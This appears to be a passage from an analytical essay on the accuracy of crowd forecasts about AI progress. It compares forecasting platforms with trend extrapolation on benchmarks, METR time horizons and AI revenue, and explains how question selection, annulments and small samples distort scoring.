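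General caution about technology explains much less, because it doesn't fit the high forecasts for research papers, computing and green technology, or the missing developments in Dillon's sample.

Sudden new methods were the main cause of the miss on MATH. Google's model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the Hypermind question was due. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. The crowd should have allowed more room for a jump, but we can't tell how much more from a single jump. If breakthroughs are rare, even an ideal crowd will be slightly too high in most years and far too low in a few, which are the years people will remember.

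Breakthroughs explain less of the bias in the AI Progress Tournament. Prieto did not think its largest errors were near misses caused by a last-minute paper. On COCO, scores had been rising without obvious jumps, and the crowd's forecast was still too low.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Steinhardt reports that after Minerva, one participant in the Persuasion Tournament cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Metaculus's forecasts for the following year were well calibrated. After o3's results in December 2024, people forecasting FrontierMath overcorrected, and their forecasts were about 10 points too high. Adding a fixed upward correction to crowd forecasts, on the theory that crowds are always too low, would have made those forecasts worse.

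Forecasters learn this way best when new scores arrive every few months. A famous conjecture gives them much less to learn from, because there are no intermediate scores before someone proves it. AI gold at the olympiad was a similar all-or-nothing achievement. The Persuasion Tournament's forecasters gave it far too low a probability, but Manifold's traders put it at 58% in early 2022. Crowds can therefore foresee such achievements, but the markets on famous problems are too few and too small to show how often crowds will miss them.

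## Do crowds beat simple trend extrapolation?

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether crowds beat simple trend extrapolation on AI questions. Searches in December 2026 found no study that chose a method for drawing the trend in advance, then scored the trend and the crowd on the same questions at the same times. The few comparisons that can be pieced together are nearly all about the end of 2025. In these, a trend line was slightly more accurate than the crowd on two benchmarks, much less accurate on a third, and clearly more accurate on AI companies' revenue.

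### From 50% to a trend line

The weakest baseline is a forecast of 50% or, for numeric questions, a uniform distribution over the question's range. The base rate is a little better. A no-change forecast assumes that the current value, such as today's best score, will stay the same until the deadline. The strongest of the four is a trend fitted to past values, with a range to allow for error.

This ranking holds on average but not on every question. When a benchmark stalls, as the reading test SQuAD 2.0 did between 2021 and 2023, a forecast of no change is exactly right and beats one that extrapolates a rising trend.

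Most published claims of skill on AI questions use only the first two baselines. Metaculus compared its crowd with 50% and with a flat curve, and Expertium compared Manifold's prices with the base rate. Researchers who specialize in forecasting benchmark scores use a harder baseline. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, compares its new method with a plain S-curve fitted to earlier scores.

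### How to build a fair trend baseline

A fair comparison between a crowd forecast and a trend extrapolation uses only trend data that was available on the day of the forecast, and leaves out any score that the question's rules would reject.

The right curve depends on the quantity. Revenue and computing power tend to grow by multiples, so the usual method is to take logarithms and fit a straight line. A benchmark percentage can't go above 100, so an S-curve suits it better:

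score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × t + b))

Here t is time, and a and b come from fitting the curve to past scores. This is the same as fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the score. If the log-odds rise by one unit a year, a score of 50% becomes 73% after one year, 88% after two and 95% after three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also tried a cruder alternative, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

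The error range for an extrapolation should come from fitting the curve to the data available at earlier dates and measuring how far off it was after the same lead time. The curve's fit to the data used to draw it is a poor substitute, because a flexible curve can fit the past very well and still forecast badly.

The last step is to score the trend forecast with the same rule used for the crowd forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the trend's probability is the share of its range above the threshold.

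### SWE-bench Verified, worked through

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a trend forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings by release date. Then they fitted an S-curve relating Chatbot Arena ratings to benchmark scores. This second step could use every model they had data on, not just the few that had set records.

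In a test on older data from six other benchmarks, the method was fitted to earlier models and used to predict later ones. Its typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. The method predicted a best score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the 80% range is about 75% to 99%. The actual best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

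The CRPS of a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation σ is

CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (result − m) / σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of z. For the trend, z is −0.64 and the CRPS is 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the same month, the Harvard student group's median forecast for that score was 94.2%. A bell curve that matches the middle half of the group's forecast has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

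| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Centre | CRPS | Skill against the flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat curve from 0% to 100% | none | 0.179 | 0 |
| No change from late 2024 | 62.2% | 0.187 | −0.05 |
| Harvard group | 94.2% | 0.106 | 0.41 |
| Fitted trend | 87% | 0.037 | 0.79 |

Against the flat curve, the Harvard group had a skill score of 0.41, close to 0.44, the best result in Metaculus's 2023 study. But its error was nearly three times that of trend extrapolation. A respectable score against a flat curve therefore doesn't show that a crowd forecasts better than simple trend extrapolation.

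The trend's error range is probably too narrow. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and the forecast looked almost a year ahead. But doubling the range would only raise the CRPS to 0.052, still half the group's. (The bell curve also puts 9% of its probability on scores above 100%, which measuring past misses in log-odds would avoid.)

The same trend would have given a 58% chance that the best score would exceed 85%. The question would have resolved no, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single threshold can make a good forecast look bad, as with the contracts on Anthropic's listing date.

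### The trend against the AI Digest survey

The Harvard group was small and unusually confident, so the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey are a better test. Pimpale and colleagues forecast three of the survey's five benchmarks for January 2026, which is close enough to the survey's deadline to compare.

| Benchmark | Starting score in the survey | Fitted trend | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
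| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Trend extrapolation was closer than the survey by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by four points on Cybench, where both forecasts were far too low. On RE-Bench, which consists of machine learning tasks, the survey was almost exactly right, while the trend was far off.

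The RE-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair to trend extrapolation. Survey respondents forecast the best score anyone would achieve, but Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's data, and METR had not tried hard to get the most out of the models. They warned that their estimate might be too low, both for this reason and because it did not account for reasoning models such as o1. Most of the survey respondents had seen o3's results and could take reasoning models into account.

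The trend predicted that a model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. The median forecast from 13 Metaculus forecasters was 21 September 2025. No model had reached 90% by the end of 2025, so the trend's date is closer than the crowd's, whatever the actual date.

### AI company revenue

The survey also asked for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The quoted starting figure was $4.7 billion, the median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question that Epoch AI checked.

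Many respondents extrapolated, assuming that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, according to Epoch AI. Their starting figure was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, their growth rate would have given a forecast of only $12.8 to $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

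A more careful trend would have come closer, using only numbers that the survey itself provided. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) lists them with their dates. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, or 2.77 times in ten months. Sixteen more months at that rate gives

3.6 × 2.77^(16/10) ≈ $18.4 billion

Anthropic went from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or ten times in 15 months. Another year at that rate gives

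1 × 10^(12/15) ≈ $6.3 billion

xAI had a single figure, $0.1 billion, and one point has no trend, so it stays as it is. The total is $24.8 billion.

| Method | Forecast | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the quoted start | $4.7 billion | 6.5 |
| Survey median | $16 billion | 1.9 |
| Two to three times the corrected start | $12.8 to $19.2 billion | 2.4 to 1.6 |
| Separate trend for each company | $24.8 billion | 1.2 |

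The careful extrapolation differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it treats OpenAI's figure as an August figure and adds four months of growth. On the same trend, OpenAI would have reached $5.4 billion by December 2024, and Epoch AI puts the real number at about $5.5 billion. Second, it applies Anthropic's own, faster growth rate to Anthropic instead of using one rate for the total. Without these adjustments, multiplying the total of $4.7 billion by OpenAI's yearly growth factor of 3.4 gives $16 billion, the same as the survey's median. Respondents may have reached that number in other ways, but the match suggests that the crowd's error came mostly from omitting these two adjustments.

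Extrapolating from OpenAI's figures for October and December 2023 alone gives $3.0 billion for June 2024 and $3.7 billion for August, close to the reported $3.4 billion and $3.6 billion. But this comparison covers one company for eight months, so a forecaster at the time would have needed a wide error range for 2025.

Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easy to pick a method that works once the answer is known. Fitting a line through all four OpenAI figures, instead of just the first and last, raises the total to about $28 billion. Using OpenAI's growth rate for Anthropic too lowers the original total to about $22 billion. All of these totals are too low, but closer than the crowd's forecast.

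Other forecasters made much the same error as the survey. In about February 2025, seven people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), and their median forecast was $15.7 billion. Their 75th percentile was $29.8 billion, just below the result. Planned Obsolescence reports that Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. The Metaculus estimate had risen to $29.9 billion by August 2025, but by then forecasters had eight months of 2025 to look at.

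### METR's time horizon

METR measures how hard a software task is by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this has nothing to do with how long the AI itself works. The measure suits a test of trend lines unusually well, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) published a fitted trend along with the data. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so

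future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time in days)

This simple rule worked very well in 2025. METR published o3's result in April and GPT-5's in August, 112 days later. The horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Extending the seven-month trend from o3 to GPT-5's date gives 2 hours 13 minutes. Some informed forecasters had thought much faster progress was possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for it reasonably compelling and wrote that it might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August.

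The harder question in 2026 was which trend to use, because models released since 2024 had improved faster than the long-run average. Their time horizon doubled every 109 days on METR's old set of tasks, and every 89 days on the revised set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added and removed tasks. The table compares three forecasts for the end of 2026 with the long-run trend and the faster one, using the fast rate that had been published when each forecast was made.

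| Forecast | Horizon at the start | Forecasters' median | Seven-month trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, mid-January (50% success) | 4 h 49 min | 24 h | 18 h | 62 h |
| Manifold, about 1 February (50%) | 5 h 21 min | just over 20 h | 20 h | about 120 h |
| Expert panel, April to May (80%) | 1 h 30 min | 3.4 h | 3.4 h | 11 h |

(The starting points in the first two rows are both for Claude Opus 4.5, before and after the revision.) Cotra deliberately forecast a little above the long-run trend, in case progress had sped up. The other two medians, from Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are almost exactly on the trend.

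The year isn't over, so nobody can score these forecasts yet, but all three already look low. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The seven-month trend gives a record of about 6 hours by then, and even the 89-day trend gives only 9. Cotra's later guess for the end of the year, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), was more than 100 hours. In May, before the expert panel's survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The panel's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months later, was only about 18 minutes higher.

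On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median forecast in about March was just under four months, and traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time below three months. The fast trend implies a doubling time of 2.9 months, so traders were betting on a slowdown.

It may never be possible to score these forecasts precisely. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's newer evaluations in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

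### Several curves can fit the same past

The gap between 20 and 120 hours comes entirely from how many years of data are included. For forecasts further ahead, the choice of curve matters just as much. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's data with a model whose growth eventually levels off, and this model matched past results better than exponential versions of it did. But an S-curve looks just like an exponential early on, so past data can hardly show whether or when growth will level off.

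Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the length of tasks AI could handle from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were improving from 3 to 30 minutes could overstate how fast they will improve afterwards.

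S-curve forecasts also go wrong on ordinary benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted an S-curve to a model's scores from the first 80,000 training steps and extended it to step 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the curve matched the early scores well but was 11 points too high by the end. On Winogrande, a similar test, it was only 2 points off. The study follows one model through training, not the field over years, but it shows why a forecast's error range shouldn't be based on how well the curve fits the early data.

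### When should judgement win?

A trend line should be hard to beat when the same process continues and new data arrive often. Both METR's time horizon in 2025 and revenue fit this description. Forecasters could see the same numbers that a trend line would be fitted to, and the best they could do was read them carefully.

People should do better than trend extrapolation when they know something that isn't in the past data, such as a limit on how high scores can go. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it had run, and other analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. An S-curve that levels off at 100% doesn't account for this. A person could lower the ceiling, but the survey's respondents mostly didn't, and some forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8.

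A trend fitted to the published totals would also have missed two changes to the rules. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks halfway through 2025. xAI bought the social network X after the revenue question had opened, and AI Digest decided to count only xAI's revenue from AI.

New methods are the biggest problem for trend extrapolation because they can make scores jump. A trend fitted before the jump is far too low, as on RE-Bench, while one that includes the jump can be far too high. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the best score rose from about 7% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. An S-curve through those two points gives 93% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. Metaculus's forecasters, who had seen the same jump, did much better.

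Sometimes there is no trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3's score, so anyone forecasting scores for the end of 2025 had to rely on judgement. This may become more common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that models now approach the maximum score within months on many tests meant to last for years, and each replacement starts with no past scores.

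## How does the choice of questions affect the record?

A published accuracy score covers only the questions that someone wrote, a platform resolved and an analyst included. A different selection can change the score even if the forecasts stay the same. For example, Metaculus's crowd scored 0.237 on one set of AI questions and 0.207 on a larger one. The selection can also make a crowd look too cautious or too bold about AI when it is neither.

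### Which questions get written?

On Metaculus, any user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish, and Metaculus tries to approve only as many as its forecasters can give proper attention. Question writers tend to pick benchmarks that are in the news and that AI hasn't solved yet, and to set thresholds that AI might or might not reach, so they are unlikely to ask whether a model can pass 20% when the best score is already 80%.

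Forecasters look worse when questions use thresholds that are uncertain to be reached. Suppose a crowd's forecast for this year's best score on a benchmark is a bell curve centred on 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that this forecast is exactly right.

| Threshold in the question | Crowd's probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Above 75% | 84% | 0.13 |
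| Above 80% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Above 85% | 16% | 0.13 |
| Above 90% | 2% | 0.02 |

If the author asks only about 80%, this crowd will score 0.25, the same as a forecaster who knows nothing, but it will average 0.11 if the author asks all five questions.

The choice of benchmarks could make AI progress look faster or slower than it is, and it is hard to tell which. Companies often compete on the benchmarks that are in the news, so scores on them may rise unusually quickly. But if models solve a benchmark within weeks of its release, nobody may ever write a forecasting question about it, and the record then leaves out some of the fastest progress.

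The mix of subjects also affects how accurate forecasters appear. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest survey helps track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research and then rapidly becomes more capable. About half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research, which respondents forecast fairly well. Their revenue forecasts were far too low, so the same people would have looked much less accurate on a survey with five questions about business and one about benchmarks.

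Question writers also leave out questions that would be hard to settle. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. It notes that fewer of the questions would suit Metaculus, which wants explicit and rigorous rules, than Manifold. We therefore know more about how well crowds forecast test scores and release dates than about how well they forecast, say, whether companies are losing control of their models.

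### How many deadlines does a question have?

When Polymarket lists one question with several deadlines, its choice of dates can decide how accurate the traders look. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, give an example from geopolitics. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, 25 contracts on whether it would do so by various dates were still trading:

| Deadline | Contracts | Price a week before the strike | Outcome |
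|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 7 | below 50% | No |
| From 28 February to before the end of March | 10 | below 50% | Yes |
| End of March or later | 8 | above 50% | Yes |

Prices were on the right side of 50% for 15 of the 25 contracts, or 60%. If Polymarket had listed only the deadlines before the end of March, prices would have been right for 7 out of 17, or 41%. If it had listed only the later deadlines, they would have been right for all 8. Traders would have held the same beliefs in all three cases. Contracts on AI releases and stock market listings have the same format, so their measured accuracy can also depend on which deadlines are listed.

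Most questions about whether something will happen by a deadline resolve no. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the yes-or-no contracts settled on Polymarket by September 2026 had resolved no, so always predicting no would have been right for 74% of them. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before resolution. That is better than always predicting no, but by a smaller margin than it is better than a coin toss.

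Looking only at events that happened misleads in the opposite direction. A day before 193 unscheduled geopolitical events, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of them. If ten contracts are each priced at 20% and two of the events happen, the prices were perfectly calibrated, but this method counts two misses and ignores the other eight contracts.

Some contracts involve hardly any forecasting. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* lists a resolved Polymarket contract on an unnamed company, evidently a placeholder. A price near zero on such a contract gets an almost perfect Brier score. If the contracts on four real companies have an average score of 0.15, adding six placeholders with scores near zero lowers the average to about 0.06.

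### Early events resolve first

A question about when something will happen can resolve as soon as it happens. If the crowd expects an event in twenty years, the question will stay unresolved for a long time unless the event comes early. The first of these questions to resolve are therefore mostly ones where the event came sooner than expected.

Suppose a crowd forecasts the dates of 40 events, each equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years. The crowd knows this, so its median forecast for each is five years from now. After two years, about eight of the events will have happened, all at least three years before the median. Anyone who looked only at those eight would conclude that the crowd badly underestimated progress, even though its forecasts gave the correct probabilities.

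Dillon found this pattern on Metaculus in July 2021. The study included 41 AI questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. Five of those six came before the 25th percentile of the crowd's forecast.

To correct for this, one has to score every question that was due, including those that haven't resolved. For each question, one takes the probability the crowd gave to the event happening by the day of the review, and checks whether it had happened. This turns "When will it happen?" into "Will it have happened by today?", which has an answer for every question. Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast, so the probabilities fall into four bands:

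| Crowd's probability of resolution by July 2021 | Questions | Resolutions expected | Resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The apparent underestimation disappears. The seven resolutions are near the low end of what the crowd expected, so if anything the crowd thought AI would progress faster than it did. Only two of the five events the crowd considered at least 75% likely had happened. But this is weak evidence, because if each had a 75% chance, two or fewer would happen about 10% of the time. Commenters also thought one of the other three questions should perhaps have resolved, and three out of five would not be unusual.

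Yes-or-no questions can resolve yes early but must usually wait for the deadline to resolve no. If an analyst downloads every resolved question today, nearly all of those with deadlines far in the future will have resolved yes. It is better to include only questions whose original deadline has passed, no matter when they resolved.

### Questions without an answer

Many AI questions on Metaculus were overdue for resolution when Dillon did the study. The person who wrote many of them said that up to 40 would be resolved within a few weeks, but 18 months later this had not happened. Dillon had analysed 64 resolved questions, so another 40 would have enlarged the sample by more than half. Metaculus says that "currently, all questions will be resolved", but sets no time limit.

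Leaving out overdue questions makes the results less precise, and could also bias them if those questions aren't a random sample. People notice when an AI does something impressive and are likely to ask for the question to be resolved, but to resolve a question as no, someone has to check that nothing happened. If the answer is no for a larger share of the overdue questions than of the resolved ones, the record makes AI progress look faster than it was and the crowd look more cautious than it was.

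The Metaculus tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy had a larger gap, with no clear answer to 42 of its 111 questions by June 2023. Some of these weren't due yet, because the longest questions looked more than six years ahead. The finding that the crowd underestimated benchmark scores comes from 32 questions, on which the results fell on average at position 0.63 in the crowd's forecasts. If ten more questions had an average position of 0.3, the overall average would fall to 0.55, which could easily be due to chance.

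Sometimes an organisation makes a question about itself unanswerable. The AI Digest survey asked about OpenAI's persuasion risk category, which OpenAI then dropped. The median forecast was 40%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.36 if the answer had been yes and 0.16 if it had been no (lower is better). If the disputed question on chemical and biological weapons counts as a yes, the average for all four risk questions would have been 0.28 with a yes on persuasion and 0.23 with a no. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasters would have done worse than that with a yes and better with a no.

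Metaculus has also closed AI questions without an answer:

- In 2018, Anthony, in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, asked whether there would be significant progress on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and the question resolved as ambiguous.
- Metaculus' *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems* (2019) was about laws that would make AI systems reveal that they are not human. It was open for more than five years, and 213 forecasters put the chance at 23%. Metaculus annulled it, so the crowd received neither the 0.05 it would have scored for a no nor the 0.59 for a yes.
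- On when an AI would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, 185 people gave a combined estimate of August 2032. Metaculus annulled this question too. On a similar question, forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. If they are right, the annulment may have removed a forecast that was years too late.

Searches in December 2026 found no annulment rate for AI questions on any platform. The closest figure comes from *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026), which covers 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts on all subjects. Only 0.4% were voided, paid out equally to yes and no, or settled in some other unusual way. However, most of the contracts were short-term, and 43% were about whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes. Long-term questions about AI are probably annulled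 more often, since Metaculus says that clear questions are harder to write about the more distant future.

Good rules can prevent some annulments. Struct's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows a Polymarket rule that keeps the contract open if the leaderboard is offline and uses another source if the leaderboard never comes back. Metaculus names a "Resolution Council" of one or more people with the authority to decide the answers to its most important questions.

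### Disputed answers

A question can also get an answer that traders reject. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome through a system called UMA, and anyone can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 4,334 disputes and 2.12 million proposed outcomes up to September 2026.

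We found no study that gives a separate dispute rate for AI. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) sorted 558 disputed contracts by subject and found that 68.6% were about sports, politics or cryptocurrency. That leaves about 175 on all other subjects, including any about AI.

Whether a contract is disputed may depend more on the source that settles it than on its subject. Mahrous found that 0.08% of contracts that used an automatic price feed were disputed, compared with 1.01% of those with no identifiable source and 1.64% of those about whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word. By analogy, contracts on a named AI leaderboard should rarely be disputed, and contracts on whether a company has "announced" something should be disputed more often.

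*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* excluded Kalshi's contract on the top AI model of April 2026 from its trading test because the contract's short rule named no leaderboard. Later versions of the rule name Arena's ranking. Kalshi's formal terms for a contract of this kind were much more precise, with three tie-breakers: the Arena score, the number of votes and the earlier release date. A trader who reads only the short rule may therefore be forecasting a slightly different question from the one the exchange will settle.

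A disputed outcome can still be correct. Wen and colleagues asked AI models with web search to judge 259 disputed contracts, and the best model agreed with the official result on 90%. But in most disputed markets, the ten largest digital wallets accounted for more than half the votes, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*.

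Among contracts with data on disputes, Mahrous found that only 0.31% were disputed. If a tenth of the disputed contracts resolved wrongly, about 0.03% of outcomes would be wrong, which would hardly affect a score that counts every contract equally. But disputed contracts had 5.8% of all trading volume, so errors could matter more in a score weighted by volume.

### Using facts from the future

An analyst can introduce bias by choosing which questions to count, even if every question has a correct answer. The 2026 study *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* did this by excluding markets that resolved within a week of opening. Three days after a market opens, forecasters can't know whether it will resolve soon enough to be excluded.

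Suppose 100 markets are about whether various companies will release a model within a month. Three days after opening, all of them are priced at 40%, which is correct because 40 of the releases will happen in time. Ten of those releases happen before the end of the first week. The filter removes those ten markets but none that will resolve no, because those can't resolve until the month is over. Of the 90 markets left, 30 resolve yes, or 33%. The prices were perfectly calibrated, but they now look about 7 points too high.

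This filter may explain some of the 8 points by which Expertium found early Manifold prices too high. Part of the rest may come from 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of them resolved yes, and their early skill score was −0.28. The 8 points are therefore not a suitable correction for AI prices.

The study also dropped markets that ended with fewer than three traders. Some markets attract a third trader only after news suggests the event will happen, while similar markets without any news are dropped. This filter would remove mostly markets that resolved no, the opposite of what the first filter does. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

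When a market resolves early, Manifold replaces its planned closing date with the date of resolution. Filtering by planned closing date therefore wouldn't fix the problem, because that date is missing for exactly the markets that the first filter wrongly removed. Manifold records when people traded, so an analyst could instead count a market's traders on day three, though Expertium worried that this might exclude too many markets. It was also difficult to keep the same markets in all three snapshots without using later information.

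Some planned dates could be recovered from the wording of the questions. Fan and colleagues took Polymarket's deadlines from the questions and their rules, and someone could do the same for Manifold markets with a stated deadline.

The study's midpoint and late prices also depend on the resolution date, which someone looking at a live market doesn't know. The AI topic's skill score of 0.637 three days before resolution therefore doesn't measure how reliable today's price is.

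Averaging a price over a market's life causes a different problem. A commenter on *Look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* gives the example of a coin-toss market priced at 50% before the toss and at 100% or 0% afterwards. If the market is open for equal lengths of time before and after the toss, its average price is 75% when the coin lands heads and 25% when it lands tails. Markets with an average of 75% would then always resolve yes, and would look underconfident even though the price was right at every moment.

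Stored dates can also mislead on other platforms. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports that some Kalshi contracts have a closing time hours or days after the outcome is public, so their last prices may only reflect the known outcome. Jia and colleagues warn that their Polymarket data show each market's details as they were when the data were collected, which may differ from what traders saw.

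### Checks before trusting a score

- **Count the missing questions.** Find out how many questions were due, how many resolved, and how many the analyst scored. Then try a pessimistic guess for the rest. If 60 questions average 0.18 and ten annulled ones would have scored 0.40 each, the overall score is 0.21.
- **Look at how the analyst chose the questions.** The selection should depend only on facts available at the time of the forecast, such as the planned deadline or the number of traders so far.
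- **Check when the analyst recorded the forecasts.** "Thirty days after opening" and "thirty days before the deadline" are times that a reader can identify in a live market, but "thirty days before resolution" often isn't.
- **Remove the easy contracts.** Recalculate the score without placeholders and contracts priced below 1% or above 99%, and see whether the crowd still beats the base rate of the remaining questions.
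- **Vary the deadlines.** If an event has several contracts, score the earliest deadline alone, then the latest. A large difference means that the platform's choice of dates is driving the result.

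## How much can a small set of related questions show?

A small set of questions gives an uncertain score, even if the questions were chosen fairly. This problem is worse for AI questions than for most, because one event can settle several of them at once. A set of 64 may therefore provide far less evidence than 64 unrelated questions would.

### The error in an average score

The standard error of an average is roughly how far it would move if someone could draw a fresh set of similar questions. For n independent questions,

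standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this number next to every language model's test score, and it works the same way for forecasts.

For Brier scores, an s of about 0.2 is realistic. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so if such events happen 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.18. For an 80% forecast, it is 0.24.

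With s = 0.2, the standard error over 64 questions is 0.2 / 8 = 0.025. Metaculus's crowd scored 0.207 on its 64 yes-or-no AI questions, which is 0.043, or 1.7 standard errors, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.158 to 0.256. The crowd was probably better than always saying 50%, but the interval just includes 0.25. Excluding 0.25 with the same average score would have taken about 85 independent questions.

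Smaller sets show much less about how accurate forecasts are. The eleven contracts on model releases and company events had an average Brier score of 0.17. Because one of them scored 0.89, the standard error is 0.076, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.34. That range includes both nearly perfect forecasts and forecasts worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

### Telling two forecasters apart

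Comparing two forecasters takes more data than most people expect. The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists. To get 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent questions has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d² / g²

where g is the true gap between their average scores and d is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same question. If g is 0.02 and d is 0.15, n is about 440.

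*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows how d could be 0.15. Suppose two forecasters always differ by 15 percentage points on questions with even odds. If one says 50% and the other 65%, the second scores 0.13 better when the event happens and 0.17 worse when it doesn't. Differences that large on single questions can easily hide an average gap of 0.02. The paper's own estimate of the number of questions needed is about 350, because it tests only whether one particular forecaster is better, not whether either is.

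A gap of 0.02 is large enough to matter. It is the difference between someone who knows the true probability of every event and someone who is off by 14 percentage points on every question.

On AI questions, the gap between Metaculus's two aggregates was 0.025 according to the company's study and 0.050 according to the forum post of April 2023. If d was 0.15, the standard error of the gap over 64 questions is 0.019. The smaller gap is then 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be luck, and the larger one is 2.7, which probably isn't. We can't calculate d without the individual scores.

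Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always gave the true probability, with others whose forecasts had random noise added. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time. In a tournament with 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

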